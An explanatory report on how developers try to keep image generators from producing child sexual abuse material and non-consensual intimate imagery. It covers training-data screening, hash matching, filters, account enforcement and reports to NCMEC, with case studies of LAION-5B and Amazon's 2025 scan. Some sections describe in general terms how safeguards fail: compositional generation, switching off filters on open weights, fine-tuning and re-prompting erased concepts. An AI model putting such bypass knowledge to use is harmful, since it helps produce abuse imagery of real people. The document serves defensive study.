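# Safeguards for releasing foundation models: data screening, content filters and abuse reporting

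## What these safeguards are and where each one acts

Generative AI models produce images, video, sound or text on request. The largest are foundation models, which people can adapt to many tasks. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) defines them as large models trained on broad data that can be adapted in this way. A model that can draw almost anything can also draw sexual images of real people and of children. Companies that release these models try to prevent this with safeguards that act on the training data, on each request and result, or on the user's account afterwards.

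Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a real person, whether authentic or fake, made or shared without that person's consent. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has a narrower term for the fakes. It defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate depiction of an identifiable individual, created with software or AI, that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. An obvious fake falls outside that definition, though it can still humiliate the person in it. The targets are mostly women and girls. According to a study cited in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 19 out of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialise in simulating the undressing of women.

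Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is, in US law, any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct that involves someone under 18. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with a generative model, whether or not the child is real. Countries differ on drawings and other fictional depictions. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, a case study by a child-safety nonprofit, lists the main harms. Realistic fakes make it harder for investigators to find real victims. Offenders make new images of children whose abuse images already circulate, and they use ordinary photographs of children as raw material for abuse or extortion. In the offender communities that Thorn sampled, realistic AI-generated images made up only about one percent of the abuse files, but the share of AI images that looked photographic rose from 66% to 82.8% between its two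 analyses. *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, records 491 reports with realistic AI-generated CSAM in 2025, up from 193 in 2024.

### What changed in 2022

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces sexual fakes from manual photo editing, which took skill and time, to the "nudification" tools that spread from 2017. The image generators of those years were unstable, handled complex scenes badly and often left visible flaws.

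Two releases in 2022 removed most of these obstacles. In April OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which turned a short written description into a nearly photographic picture, but kept the model on its own servers. In August Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which had similar abilities, as a download. Within months other developers had added tools that used a few ordinary photographs of a person to adapt the model to make pictures of them, along with interfaces that required no technical knowledge. The fakes had mostly shown celebrities until then, but these tools made anyone with a few pictures online a possible target.

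### One generator, from data to police report

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts safeguards by stage: data curation, training, evaluation, deployment and post-deployment monitoring. Stability AI's image generators are a convenient example because the company has described its practice at each stage. Most of what follows is the company's own account, taken from its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* for April 2024 to April 2025.

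**Data screening** comes before training. The company takes images from the public web, partners and its own synthetic data, and avoids adult websites. It then runs classifiers, models that score an image for a category such as nudity, and drops the images they flag. It also compared a subset of its training data with lists of known abuse images by hash matching (comparing short file fingerprints) and found no matches. This is only mildly reassuring, because the check left out some of the data and can't find images that aren't already on a list.

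During training and before release, the company uses fine-tuning and small add-on sets of weights to suppress unwanted abilities in the model itself. Testers then try to provoke bad output. Even attempting to produce CSAM is generally illegal, so Stability AI used requests for adult nudity and sexual activity as an indicator. It tested every model this way and reported no child-safety problems. A UK police unit also tested Stable Diffusion 3 before release and could not get it to produce CSAM. According to NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a technical overview from the US standards agency, how far testers can infer one ability from another this way remains an open research question.

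Once the model is in use, an **input filter** checks each request before the model generates anything. The simplest kind is a list of forbidden words, which works poorly for words that have both innocent and harmful meanings. Classifiers can take the whole request into account. If users can upload pictures, the filter has to check those too. Stability AI scores uploads for sexual content and compares them with known abuse images.

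An **output filter** checks the generated image before the user receives it. It can catch a sexual image generated from an innocent-looking request that passed the input filter. NIST found little public information on how developers train these filters or what the filters block.

**Account enforcement** acts on the user rather than the image. Its legal basis is the acceptable use policy, a binding list of prohibited uses. Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibitions, and 21 of the policies explicitly ruled out child harm or CSAM. These policies let developers limit a user's requests or close the account, but few details of enforcement are usually disclosed. At Stability AI, moderators review flagged material and a sample of unflagged material, then warn users or disable accounts. Users can appeal, and appeals reveal some mistakes. Anthropic's *Transparency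 Hub* lists 398,000 appeals against bans of every kind in the first half of 2026, and 42,000 overturned bans.

A **user report** can alert a company to misuse that its automatic checks missed. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* gives an address for reporting misuse, but the company received no user reports about CSAM during the year. This is weak evidence that no one used its models to make CSAM, because someone who finds a fake of themselves online may not know which model produced it.

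The last step is a **report to the authorities**. US companies report suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports on to police. Stability AI sent 13 reports in the year. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 for January to June 2026. Anthropic sent 15,079 in the same six months, including 12,614 from hash matches and 2,018 from a classifier for abuse images not yet on any list.

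These totals can include images that users uploaded, not only images that the models made. A hash match means that a file was already known, so most of Anthropic's reports presumably concern uploads. Differences between totals may reflect the size of each service or how thorough its detection is.

### Why removing illegal images is not enough

Keeping CSAM out of a model's training data may not prevent the model from producing it, because image models can combine things they learned separately. For example, an early image model could draw a chair in the shape of an avocado without any such chair in its training data. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) applies this point to the legal definition of CSAM, which has two parts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model that has learned each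 part from lawful images may be able to combine them. NIST calls this compositional generation and extends the point to adults, since a person who appears only fully clothed in the training data could still end up in a sexual image.

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used coloured shapes to measure how reliably diffusion models combine concepts. Diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, start from random noise and remove it step by step. The models trained on 11 of the 32 possible pairs of colour and shape. When prompted for pairs left out of training, they got the shape right 93% of the time and the colour 94.5%. Both figures reached 100% when training covered three quarters of the pairs. Accuracy rose consistently with the number of different pairs in training, but not with the number of examples of each pair.

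The models did badly on other combinations. With shape and number of objects, they got the shape right only 10% to 14% of the time, however many pairs they had seen. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, had already found similar unevenness in a real product, Stable Diffusion 2.1, which could recolour a lizard but tended to change the background or lighting when asked for a panda in a new colour. Their explanation is that success at a combination depends on the product of the separate skills. If a picture needs three skills and the model manages each half the time, it succeeds about one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). At 90% for each skill, it succeeds 73% of the time. The ability to combine skills can therefore appear rather suddenly during training, and a developer who tests a weaker version may miss it.

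These experiments used simple geometric figures, and both teams warn against applying the numbers to large models. The real cases don't settle the question either. Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on sexual images of adults alongside ordinary images of children, as Thorn notes, but its training data also contained some actual CSAM, so we can't tell from its misuse which source mattered more. Still, because a model might combine the two kinds of legal images, developers must remove at least one of them, either children or sexual content, and not just the illegal images that contain both. Child-safety groups recommend removing children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and the 2024 industry principles adopted this approach.

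Developers have less choice about what to remove from training data to prevent non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Anyone could be a victim, so protecting people by removing images of them would mean removing all images of people, and a model that cannot draw people is of little use to most customers. Developers therefore have to remove sexual content instead.

### Thresholds, recall and precision

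All of these filters make mistakes, and three terms help describe them. A classifier gives each image a score, say from 0 to 1, and the image counts as a hit if its score reaches the **threshold**. **Recall** is the share of harmful images that the classifier catches. **Precision** is the share of its hits that are harmful.

Take an invented set of 1,000 images, of which 50 are harmful.

| Threshold | Hits | Truly harmful hits | Recall | Precision |
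|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 40 of 50 = 80% | 40 of 60 = 67% |
| 0.5 | 130 | 48 | 48 of 50 = 96% | 48 of 130 = 37% |

Lowering the threshold cuts the missed images from ten to two but raises the number of harmless images wrongly flagged from 20 to 82. The right setting depends on how the filter is used. When a developer screens training data, a wrong flag loses them one picture, though many can make the model worse. In a live service, a wrong flag blocks a customer, and in a report to the police it can put an innocent person under suspicion.

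Precision also depends on how rare the harmful images are. Suppose only 5 of the 1,000 are harmful and the classifier's error rates at the 0.8 threshold stay the same. The classifier then catches 4 of the harmful images and wrongly flags about 21 others, so precision drops from 67% to 16%. This is why companies have people review what automatic filters flag.

High recall can be inadequate too. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic methods for finding children in captioned images, and the best found 94%. The datasets behind image generators can hold billions of pictures, so missing 6% of the images of children would leave millions of them in place.

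These safeguards all assume that someone can tell which images are harmful. People can mostly recognise nudity, but age is harder to judge, and human judgements of it are biased. NIST cites research in which most adults saw Black girls aged 5 to 14 as more adult-like than white girls of the same age. Consent is harder still because it isn't visible in an image. Many nude images are consensual or show nobody real, so even a perfect nudity classifier would be poor at identifying non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Under the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, consent to the creation of an intimate image does not establish consent to its publication, so an image made with consent can still be unlawful to publish.

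Consent is irrelevant to filtering CSAM, because a child cannot give it and the material is illegal regardless. For NCII, providers have to filter on a proxy for consent. They can refuse all nudity, which also blocks lawful uses, or refuse requests that name or show real people. Only the person depicted reliably knows whether they consented, and they usually don't learn of the image until it exists.

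### Closed and open-weight models

Which of these safeguards a provider can apply depends on how it releases the model. Users of a **closed model** send requests to the provider's servers, while users of an **open-weight model** download the parameters and run the model themselves.

OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 closed, screened its training data, filtered prompts and outputs, required users to register and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers got some sexual images past these filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make NCII of chosen individuals at scale. Controlling the servers helps only if the provider uses that control to prevent misuse. They note that xAI's Grok service, which is also closed, was widely misused to make NCII from late December 2025.

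A provider that publishes the weights gives up most of these safeguards. It no longer sees the requests or the images, so it has no accounts to close and nothing to report to NCMEC. It may include a filter with the download, but the user can switch it off. It may also attach a licence, but it can hardly enforce one against people it cannot observe. It cannot recall a version it has already released, though it can correct the next one. Stability AI therefore promises prompt and output filters only for its hosted services. It argues that releasing weights is still worthwhile because researchers and authorities can then examine how the model operates.

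Creţu and colleagues put the difference into a formula. Let *r* be the chance that a single request produces the forbidden image. After *n* independent requests, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. They define *Q* as the number of requests needed to reach some chosen chance of success, *t*₁ as the time spent modifying the model beforehand, and *t*₂ as the time each request takes. A model counts as secure against a given attacker if

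*t*₁ + *t*₂ × *Q* ≥ *t*_max,

where *t*_max is a period the developer picks, such as 20 years.

In a closed service the user normally cannot modify the model, so *t*₁ is zero and the defence is to make *Q* very large. If *r* is 1%, a 95% chance of success takes 299 requests. A patient user can easily send that many, but a provider that monitors its accounts has 299 chances to notice. On a private computer, no provider monitors the requests, and the user can also fine-tune the model, which raises *r* directly. An open-weight developer therefore has to make *t*₁ large. Ideally, modifying the model would take about as much effort as training a new one from scratch.

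*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) requires any safeguard in an open-weight model to survive hostile fine-tuning, but nobody has a dependable way to achieve this yet. The framework describes current methods as promising but hard to make robust. Developers can first offer a model as a hosted service and watch how people misuse it before publishing the weights. After publication, only the safeguards built into the model itself remain, starting with the choice of training data. If developers screen that data carefully, a user can still misuse the model but must first teach it what it lacks.

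## Known abuse images in the LAION-5B training set

The first Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5.85 billion captioned images. LAION, a German nonprofit, released it in 2022 so that researchers outside the large companies could study how such models work. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt text, the short description a page supplies for people who cannot see the picture. They downloaded each image and used CLIP, an OpenAI model that compares pictures with text, to score how well it matched its alt text. They removed about 90% of the 50 billion candidates because their scores were too low.

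LAION-5B is a table that lists each image's web address, caption and size, along with a score for how likely the image is to be sexual. LAION did not publish the images, so anyone who wants to train a model on them has to download them from the original websites.

LAION's classifier flagged about 3% of the images as "not safe for work". LAION kept most of these, let users decide whether to include them, and strongly advised using the dataset only for academic research. Companies used it for products anyway. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that the developers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen disclosed training on LAION data.

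LAION tried to remove illegal images using CLIP and a list of keywords, but it knew this was unreliable. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* quotes LAION's lead engineer telling a researcher that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". LAION's software had to download every image to score it, so it could also have checked each one against lists of known CSAM, a better method that already existed.

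### How hash matching works

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and the same file always gives the same string. A hotline that is legally allowed to hold abuse images computes the hash of each confirmed image and adds it to a list. A company runs the same function on its own files and compares the results with the list. If a hash matches, the company can remove and report the file without anyone there having to open it.

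**Cryptographic hashes**, such as MD5 and SHA-1, match only identical files, so a match is almost certainly correct. The method misses every altered copy, because resizing a picture or saving it at a different quality changes its hash. Pictures that circulate online for years are often altered in these ways.

**Perceptual hashes** are based on a picture's appearance, so a small change to the picture changes the hash only slightly. The best known is Microsoft's PhotoDNA. The software measures how far apart two hashes are and counts a hit if the distance is below a threshold. In a simple scheme with hashes of 64 ones and zeros, a resized copy might differ from the original in 3 places and an unrelated picture in about 32. A threshold of 8 would catch the copy and ignore the other picture. As with classifiers, a looser threshold produces more false hits, which matters a great deal in scans as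 large as Amazon's 2025 scan of web training data.

The main hash lists belong to NCMEC in the United States, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe who may have the images and the hashes, mainly under US law. Hotlines and police may hold the images. AI developers may obtain the hashes but, with narrow exceptions, not the images. The general public may have neither.

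Researchers who suspect that a dataset contains child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can't legally search it for the images. Anyone who comes across one may have to report it, and seeing it could be traumatic. People who worked with LAION-5B had noticed disturbing captions, but nobody had measured the problem before late 2023.

### Thiel's study

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a way to count the abuse images without viewing them. David Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the misuse of online technology. He explained the method in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). The work began in September 2023 with a tip from someone who had found suspicious entries and couldn't get anyone to act. PhotoDNA found no matches in that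 person's sample, so Thiel's team looked for a better way to choose which images to check.

The PhotoDNA service accepted only about five web addresses a second, so checking all 5.85 billion in LAION-5B would have taken 37 years. The Stanford team therefore started with the images that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be sexual. It sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked the images so that nobody at Stanford had to download them. The team passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could lawfully view them. The staff removed false matches and noted cases where they could not judge the person's age.

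The team then searched for images similar to the confirmed matches, using the numerical descriptions of images that came with LAION-5B. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one portion of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 similar images, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA recognised 88 of these, which were copies of only 43 different pictures. The duplicates are a problem in themselves because a model is more likely to reproduce a picture that appears many times in its training data, and these pictures show real victims.

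Two other checks covered images that PhotoDNA could not match. A classifier made by Thorn estimated how likely an unlisted image was to be CSAM, and the Canadian centre reviewed the images with the highest scores. The team also compared cryptographic hashes from NCMEC with those already in LAION's data, which could identify an image even if it had since gone offline.

The team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the team found 3,226 suspected items, 1,008 of which outside organisations had validated.

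The true number is almost certainly higher than 1,008. The team examined only about half a percent of the dataset, although it chose the part most likely to contain abuse images. About 30% of the links it tried were dead, and some of those images may still have been online when developers downloaded them for training. Hash matching could find only images already on a list. The figure of 3,226 is a less certain minimum because it includes items that no outsider confirmed, but the search behind it had the same gaps. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the real total could be two to five times what he found.

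Even five times as many images would be a tiny share of the dataset's 5.85 billion. Thiel's report concluded that the abuse images probably had some influence on Stable Diffusion's output of CSAM, in addition to the model's ability to combine sexual content with children, but it did not claim that they explain why the model could produce it. The legal problem was clearer, because anyone who had downloaded all of the dataset's images almost certainly possessed CSAM, whether they knew it or not.

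### How LAION repaired the dataset

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the findings only on the 19th, from the press, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks. The complaint is reasonable, because an earlier warning would have let LAION take the links down sooner.

The links were hard to remove safely because public datasets usually keep a history of every change. If a new version had removed only the illegal links, anyone could have compared it with the old one to find exactly where the images were. Thiel initially hoped that deleting the links would be enough, but came to think that the dataset needed much larger changes.

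LAION obtained 14 million hashes from the Canadian centre, 2.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation and 3,114 from Thiel. It had computed MD5 and SHA-1 hashes for the images in LAION-5B in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so it could compare the hashes without opening any links. It found and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel's report had counted as validated. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children.

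LAION re-released the dataset on 30 August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. It also removed tens of millions of other entries, so that comparing the old and new datasets would not reveal which links were illegal. One version leaves out about 65 million entries that had both a very high score for sexual content and suspicious words. A stricter version leaves out 176 million, including most of the sexual content.

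LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and argues that it refutes claims of many thousands. But it is an upper bound only for images that LAION's partners already knew about in July 2024, and it depends on exact matching, which misses altered copies. The Canadian hotline's hashes matched 1,129 links and the British hotline's matched 18, so the two lists, with 16 million hashes in all, account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236. They missed the other 1,089 or more, nearly half, which came only from Thiel's list. Some of those may have been on NCMEC's list, which LAION does not mention using, and others were presumably altered copies or new images.

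### Old copies and finished models

Re-LAION-5B did not change copies of the old dataset that people had already downloaded. LAION urged the owners of those copies to delete anything that was not in the new version, but could not force them to. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that no central authority hosts the actual images, which makes an open dataset hard to clean or withdraw.

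Models already trained on the data did not change either. Training slightly adjusts millions of numbers in the model for each picture, so there is no separate file of that picture to delete afterwards. The surest remedy, according to Kale and colleagues, is to retrain the model from scratch without the illegal images. This can be prohibitively expensive, and the person who discovers the problem may not be the developer. Cheaper methods are meant to remove a concept from a trained model, but users can sometimes bring it back with the right prompt.

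Releasing a retrained model would not remove the old one from people's computers. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) quotes Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian centre as saying "We can't take that back" about an early Stable Diffusion model.

In his 2023 report, Thiel asked platforms to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless the models had safety measures. When the cleaned dataset appeared, he praised LAION's improvements and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway, which had released version 1.5, had removed it the day before from Hugging Face, a large public library of models. Runway described the removal as the planned retirement of an unmaintained model. A researcher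 had asked the company a few days earlier why the model was still available.

By then there were probably thousands of models derived from version 1.5. Thorn reported in a November 2024 case study for the Partnership on AI that such models were still the most popular means of making AI-generated CSAM in the dark-web communities it studied.

Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn suggested in 2023 that hosting sites could use hash matching on the models themselves. Thorn has since compiled a list of hashes of models known to produce CSAM. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) includes the list in a survey of safety tools. Such a list can stop people from uploading the same file again, but because the hashes are cryptographic, it will not match a model that someone has trained even a little further.

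### New images and other datasets

Hash matching screens training data accurately and with little computation, and it spares people from looking at the images. Any developer who downloads pictures from the web can use it, and LAION now recommends it. But hash lists include an image only after a hotline has found and assessed it, and generative models have made new images easy to produce. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

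Finding abuse images that aren't on a list of known material requires a classifier, which makes more mistakes than matching against the list. A classifier is also hard to build, because most organisations can't lawfully hold the examples needed to train one. Kale and colleagues add that there is no public benchmark for comparing such classifiers.

A single check can also miss known images. Some of the images in Thiel's study were on large social networks that scan for CSAM. He suggested that users had posted them before the networks began scanning, or before the images were on a list. Developers likewise need to recheck datasets as the lists grow.

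In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported abuse images in another dataset, NudeNet. Researchers use its more than 700,000 images to train nudity detectors, which many safeguards depend on. Through image matching and manual review, the centre found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be CSAM or other abusive material involving minors. More than 120 of them showed identified or known victims. The overall rate, about one image in a thousand, is far higher than anyone has found in LAION-5B, but NudeNet drew partly on pornography sites and the centre counted a wider range of material. The centre did not look for abuse images that it didn't already know.

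The dataset had been available for download since June 2019. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. According to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, Google suspended the accounts of Mark Russo, an app developer, after he downloaded the dataset and uploaded it to his Google Drive, unaware of what it contained. He reported the dataset, which led to its removal, but couldn't get back into his accounts for months.

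Thiel's team scanned only LAION-5B, but other datasets may contain some of the same material. CommonPool, a later public dataset, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both draw on Common Crawl. Outsiders can check public datasets like these, but Thiel had no way to check his suspicion that other companies' private training data had similar problems. Developers have since become more guarded about their data, and *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that it is now hard to tell how much current image models rely on LAION.

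## Amazon's 2025 scan of web training data

Amazon, which trains its own foundation models, has published figures for the kind of private training data that Thiel could not check. In 2025 the company automatically scanned billions of items from the public web for matches with known CSAM. It removed every match before training and reported it to the CyberTipline, for a total of 1,098,047 reports that year.

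Almost all of the reports were mistakes. People at Amazon later reviewed the matches and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, and the company retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

In 2024 Amazon reported 30,744 items from its AI datasets and the models it hosts, so the number grew about 36-fold in a year. The company has not said how much of the increase came from scanning more data and how much from looser matching. Amazon also reported 21,437 images from its photo storage service, Amazon Photos, in 2025, after human reviewers checked each match. It sent about 50 times as many reports from the web scan, without a human check.

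### When Amazon published the review

In January 2026 Bloomberg revealed that Amazon had made most of the AI-related reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline in 2025. In The Star's version of the investigation, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, a company spokesperson acknowledged "a high percentage of false positives" but gave no number. Amazon said it would share broad data in March. On 31 March NCMEC published early figures for 2025 in *The Work Never Stops* (2026), which listed 1.1 million reports from Amazon and did not mention a retraction.

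The earliest dated account of the review is a letter of 22 April 2026, in which Amazon (2026) gave the results to Senator Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, who had asked about the reports two weeks earlier. Grassley released the letter on 1 June, along with those of seven other companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Amazon, TikTok Send Youth Online Safety Reports to Senate* (2026). Amazon also put the figures on its website, but that page has no date, so the results may have been public before 1 June.

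The results are Amazon's own. NCMEC could not have worked them out from the original reports, which contained neither the images nor their hashes.

### Why most of the matches were false

The tool's precision was 4,376 ÷ 1,098,047, or about 0.4%. For each real abuse image, it flagged about 250 items that were not CSAM. Low precision alone doesn't show that a detector often makes mistakes. To measure how often it wrongly flags harmless items, we need the false-positive rate, which is the share of those items that it flags.

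The calculation depends on how many items Amazon scanned, and the company says only "billions". If the number was two billion, the false-positive rate was

1,093,671 ÷ (2,000,000,000 − 4,376) ≈ 0.055%.

On that assumption, the tool wrongly flagged about one harmless item in 1,800, or 0.056%. If Amazon scanned ten billion items, the rate was 0.011%. The precision is 0.4% in either case.

Most of the tool's hits were false, despite its low error rate, because abuse images were so rare. In a scan of two billion items, it found an average of about two real abuse images per million. Nearly all the items in each million were harmless, and a 0.055% error rate on those gives 547 false hits.

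The general formula uses three quantities. Let *p* be the share of items that are CSAM, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Then

precision = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is tiny too. The table applies the same false-positive rate to three hypothetical collections of a million items, assuming for simplicity that the detector misses nothing.

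| Share of items that are CSAM | True hits | False hits | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 541 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 547 | 15% |
| 1 in 457,000 | 2.2 | 547 | 0.4% |

A detector that works well on a suspect's hard drive, where abuse images may be common, can therefore provide almost no evidence about a single picture from the open web. Half of Amazon's hits would have been real only if the tool had wrongly flagged about 1/250 as many images without missing any more abuse images.

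Amazon has not published its tool's recall, so outsiders cannot tell how much CSAM it missed. Its count of 4,376 is a minimum for the data scanned, because the tool looked only for known images. The count is of the same order of magnitude as the 2,236 links that LAION removed from a dataset of 5.85 billion. Amazon's rate of finding known abuse images was about six times LAION's if it scanned two billion items, but nearly the same if it scanned ten billion. Some difference would be unsurprising, since LAION used only exact matching.

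### Deleting an image and reporting it

Amazon told Bloomberg that it chose an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. This is easy to defend as a rule for deleting training data. If Amazon scanned two billion items, it wrongly flagged about one in 1,800, and losing those is unlikely to make a model worse. The damage would be greater if the tool consistently removed one kind of harmless picture, but Amazon has not described what it wrongly flagged.

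If one hit in 251 is real, deleting all the hits is worthwhile as long as leaving one abuse image in the training data is more than 250 times as bad as losing one harmless picture. Most people would readily accept that it is, since an abuse image is illegal to possess, shows a real victim and may affect what the model can produce. But one in 251 is an average. Weaker matches are less likely to be real, so beyond some point, loosening the threshold further removes harmless data for almost no benefit.

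A false report takes up the time of people who are looking for children in danger. US law requires companies to report apparent CSAM that they become aware of, so Amazon couldn't delete real abuse images without reporting them. But it could have checked the images before reporting them. At one minute per image, checking all 1,098,047 would take about 18,300 hours, or nine years of work for one person. A company of Amazon's size can afford this, and it did eventually review them all.

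Investigators could not use Amazon's reports, even when the match was real. NCMEC told Grassley that none of the 1.1 million reports was actionable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Fallon McNulty, who directs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon provided almost nothing about where the images came from or whether they were still online. Without the files or their web addresses, NCMEC could not identify the 4,376 real images or ask websites to take them down.

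Amazon defended its reports in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. The company said it had told NCMEC in 2024, when it set up a separate channel for these reports, that they would lack the information needed for action. It said this was because the data came from third parties, and that the separate channel kept these reports from diluting its others.

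The separate channel had some value because it kept these matches apart from the human-checked ones from Amazon Photos. The reports also named no users, so the mistakes put no one under suspicion, as a mistaken report about a customer's files can. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn discusses one such case in *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit* (2025). The two companies were sued for wrongly reporting material as CSAM.

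The claim that Amazon lacked the necessary information is less convincing. By April 2026 the company had found web addresses for at least some of the confirmed images and sent them to NCMEC. An Amazon representative had also told NCMEC that the systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain" information about the content or the user, so at least part of the gap came from how Amazon built them. NCMEC also could not have known from a warning about missing detail that nearly all of the reports would be wrong.

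Other developers also scan their training data. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found possible CSAM this way and reported it, while Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data. McNulty said that the other companies together had made only "a handful" of such reports, and that these included more detail about the source. NCMEC's March figures give a total of more than 12,000, which is still only about one for every 90 from Amazon. The other companies may have scanned less data, used a stricter threshold or checked their matches before reporting, so their lower numbers don't show that their data was cleaner.

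Amazon could have kept its loose threshold for deletion and used a stricter one for reporting, which is simple to do with perceptual hashes. For example, with invented thresholds and the hashes of 64 ones and zeros described earlier, a company might delete every image whose hash differs from a listed one in 12 places or fewer, but automatically report only those that differ in 3 or fewer. People would review the matches in between and report those they confirmed. A careful company might want people to check the close matches too.

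In 2026, Amazon added filters to reduce false matches, and people now review matches from the public web before the company reports them. The reports include the file, its name and the web address it came from, according to an August update from NCMEC summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* also notes significant improvement in the early months of 2026.

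Amazon says that the new filters "substantially reduce" the false-positive rate, but gives no figure. It also hasn't said whether the filters affect which images it deletes. If they do, the company may be getting fewer false matches but leaving more altered copies of abuse images in its training data.

### How the reports became a wave of AI-generated images

For six months before Bloomberg's investigation, many people took Amazon's reports as evidence of AI-generated CSAM. The CyberTipline form has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Under NCMEC's technical documentation, the corresponding label on a file is only for content believed to be AI-generated. But companies also tick the box when a user types a request for CSAM or uploads a known abuse image to an AI service, and when they find such an image in their training data.

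In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Its headline said that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports, or 78%. Other news outlets repeated the story, as did a press release for a Senate bill on keeping CSAM out of AI models. In a blog post that autumn, NCMEC called the increase alarming but did not explain that the checkbox could mean several things.

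In January 2026 Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn responded the same day in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. She already knew from interviewing NCMEC and several companies for a study in 2025 that companies used the AI checkbox on NCMEC's reporting form inconsistently. She mainly criticized the form, writing that NCMEC had known about the ambiguity for at least a year and should replace the single checkbox with options that show what part AI played. Lawmakers had been making policy based on a false picture of the problem, and the public could easily have concluded that Amazon's models were unusually prone to producing CSAM when the company was screening its data.

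According to Pfefferkorn's 30 January summary of its reply, NCMEC had begun overhauling its reporting system, which would take several years and allow more detailed reports. But companies decide what to put in their reports, so they could still leave information out. NCMEC also said it had learned of the false matches only the week before and was very frustrated.

Pfefferkorn then criticised Amazon more sharply, saying it should not knowingly flood NCMEC with reports that were "useless at best and false positives at worst". Amazon could have prevented the confusion by explaining at the start, in a few sentences, that it was scanning training data with a loose threshold. She also asked why NCMEC had not found this out, given that reports from Amazon's AI division had risen from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000. The two organisations evidently talked, since McNulty said her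 team had told Amazon that the reports were unusable.

Both criticisms seem right, but they concern different failures. A checkbox for training data would have stopped people from mistaking Amazon's reports for reports of AI-generated images. It would not have shown that most of the matches were false, because only Amazon had the images.

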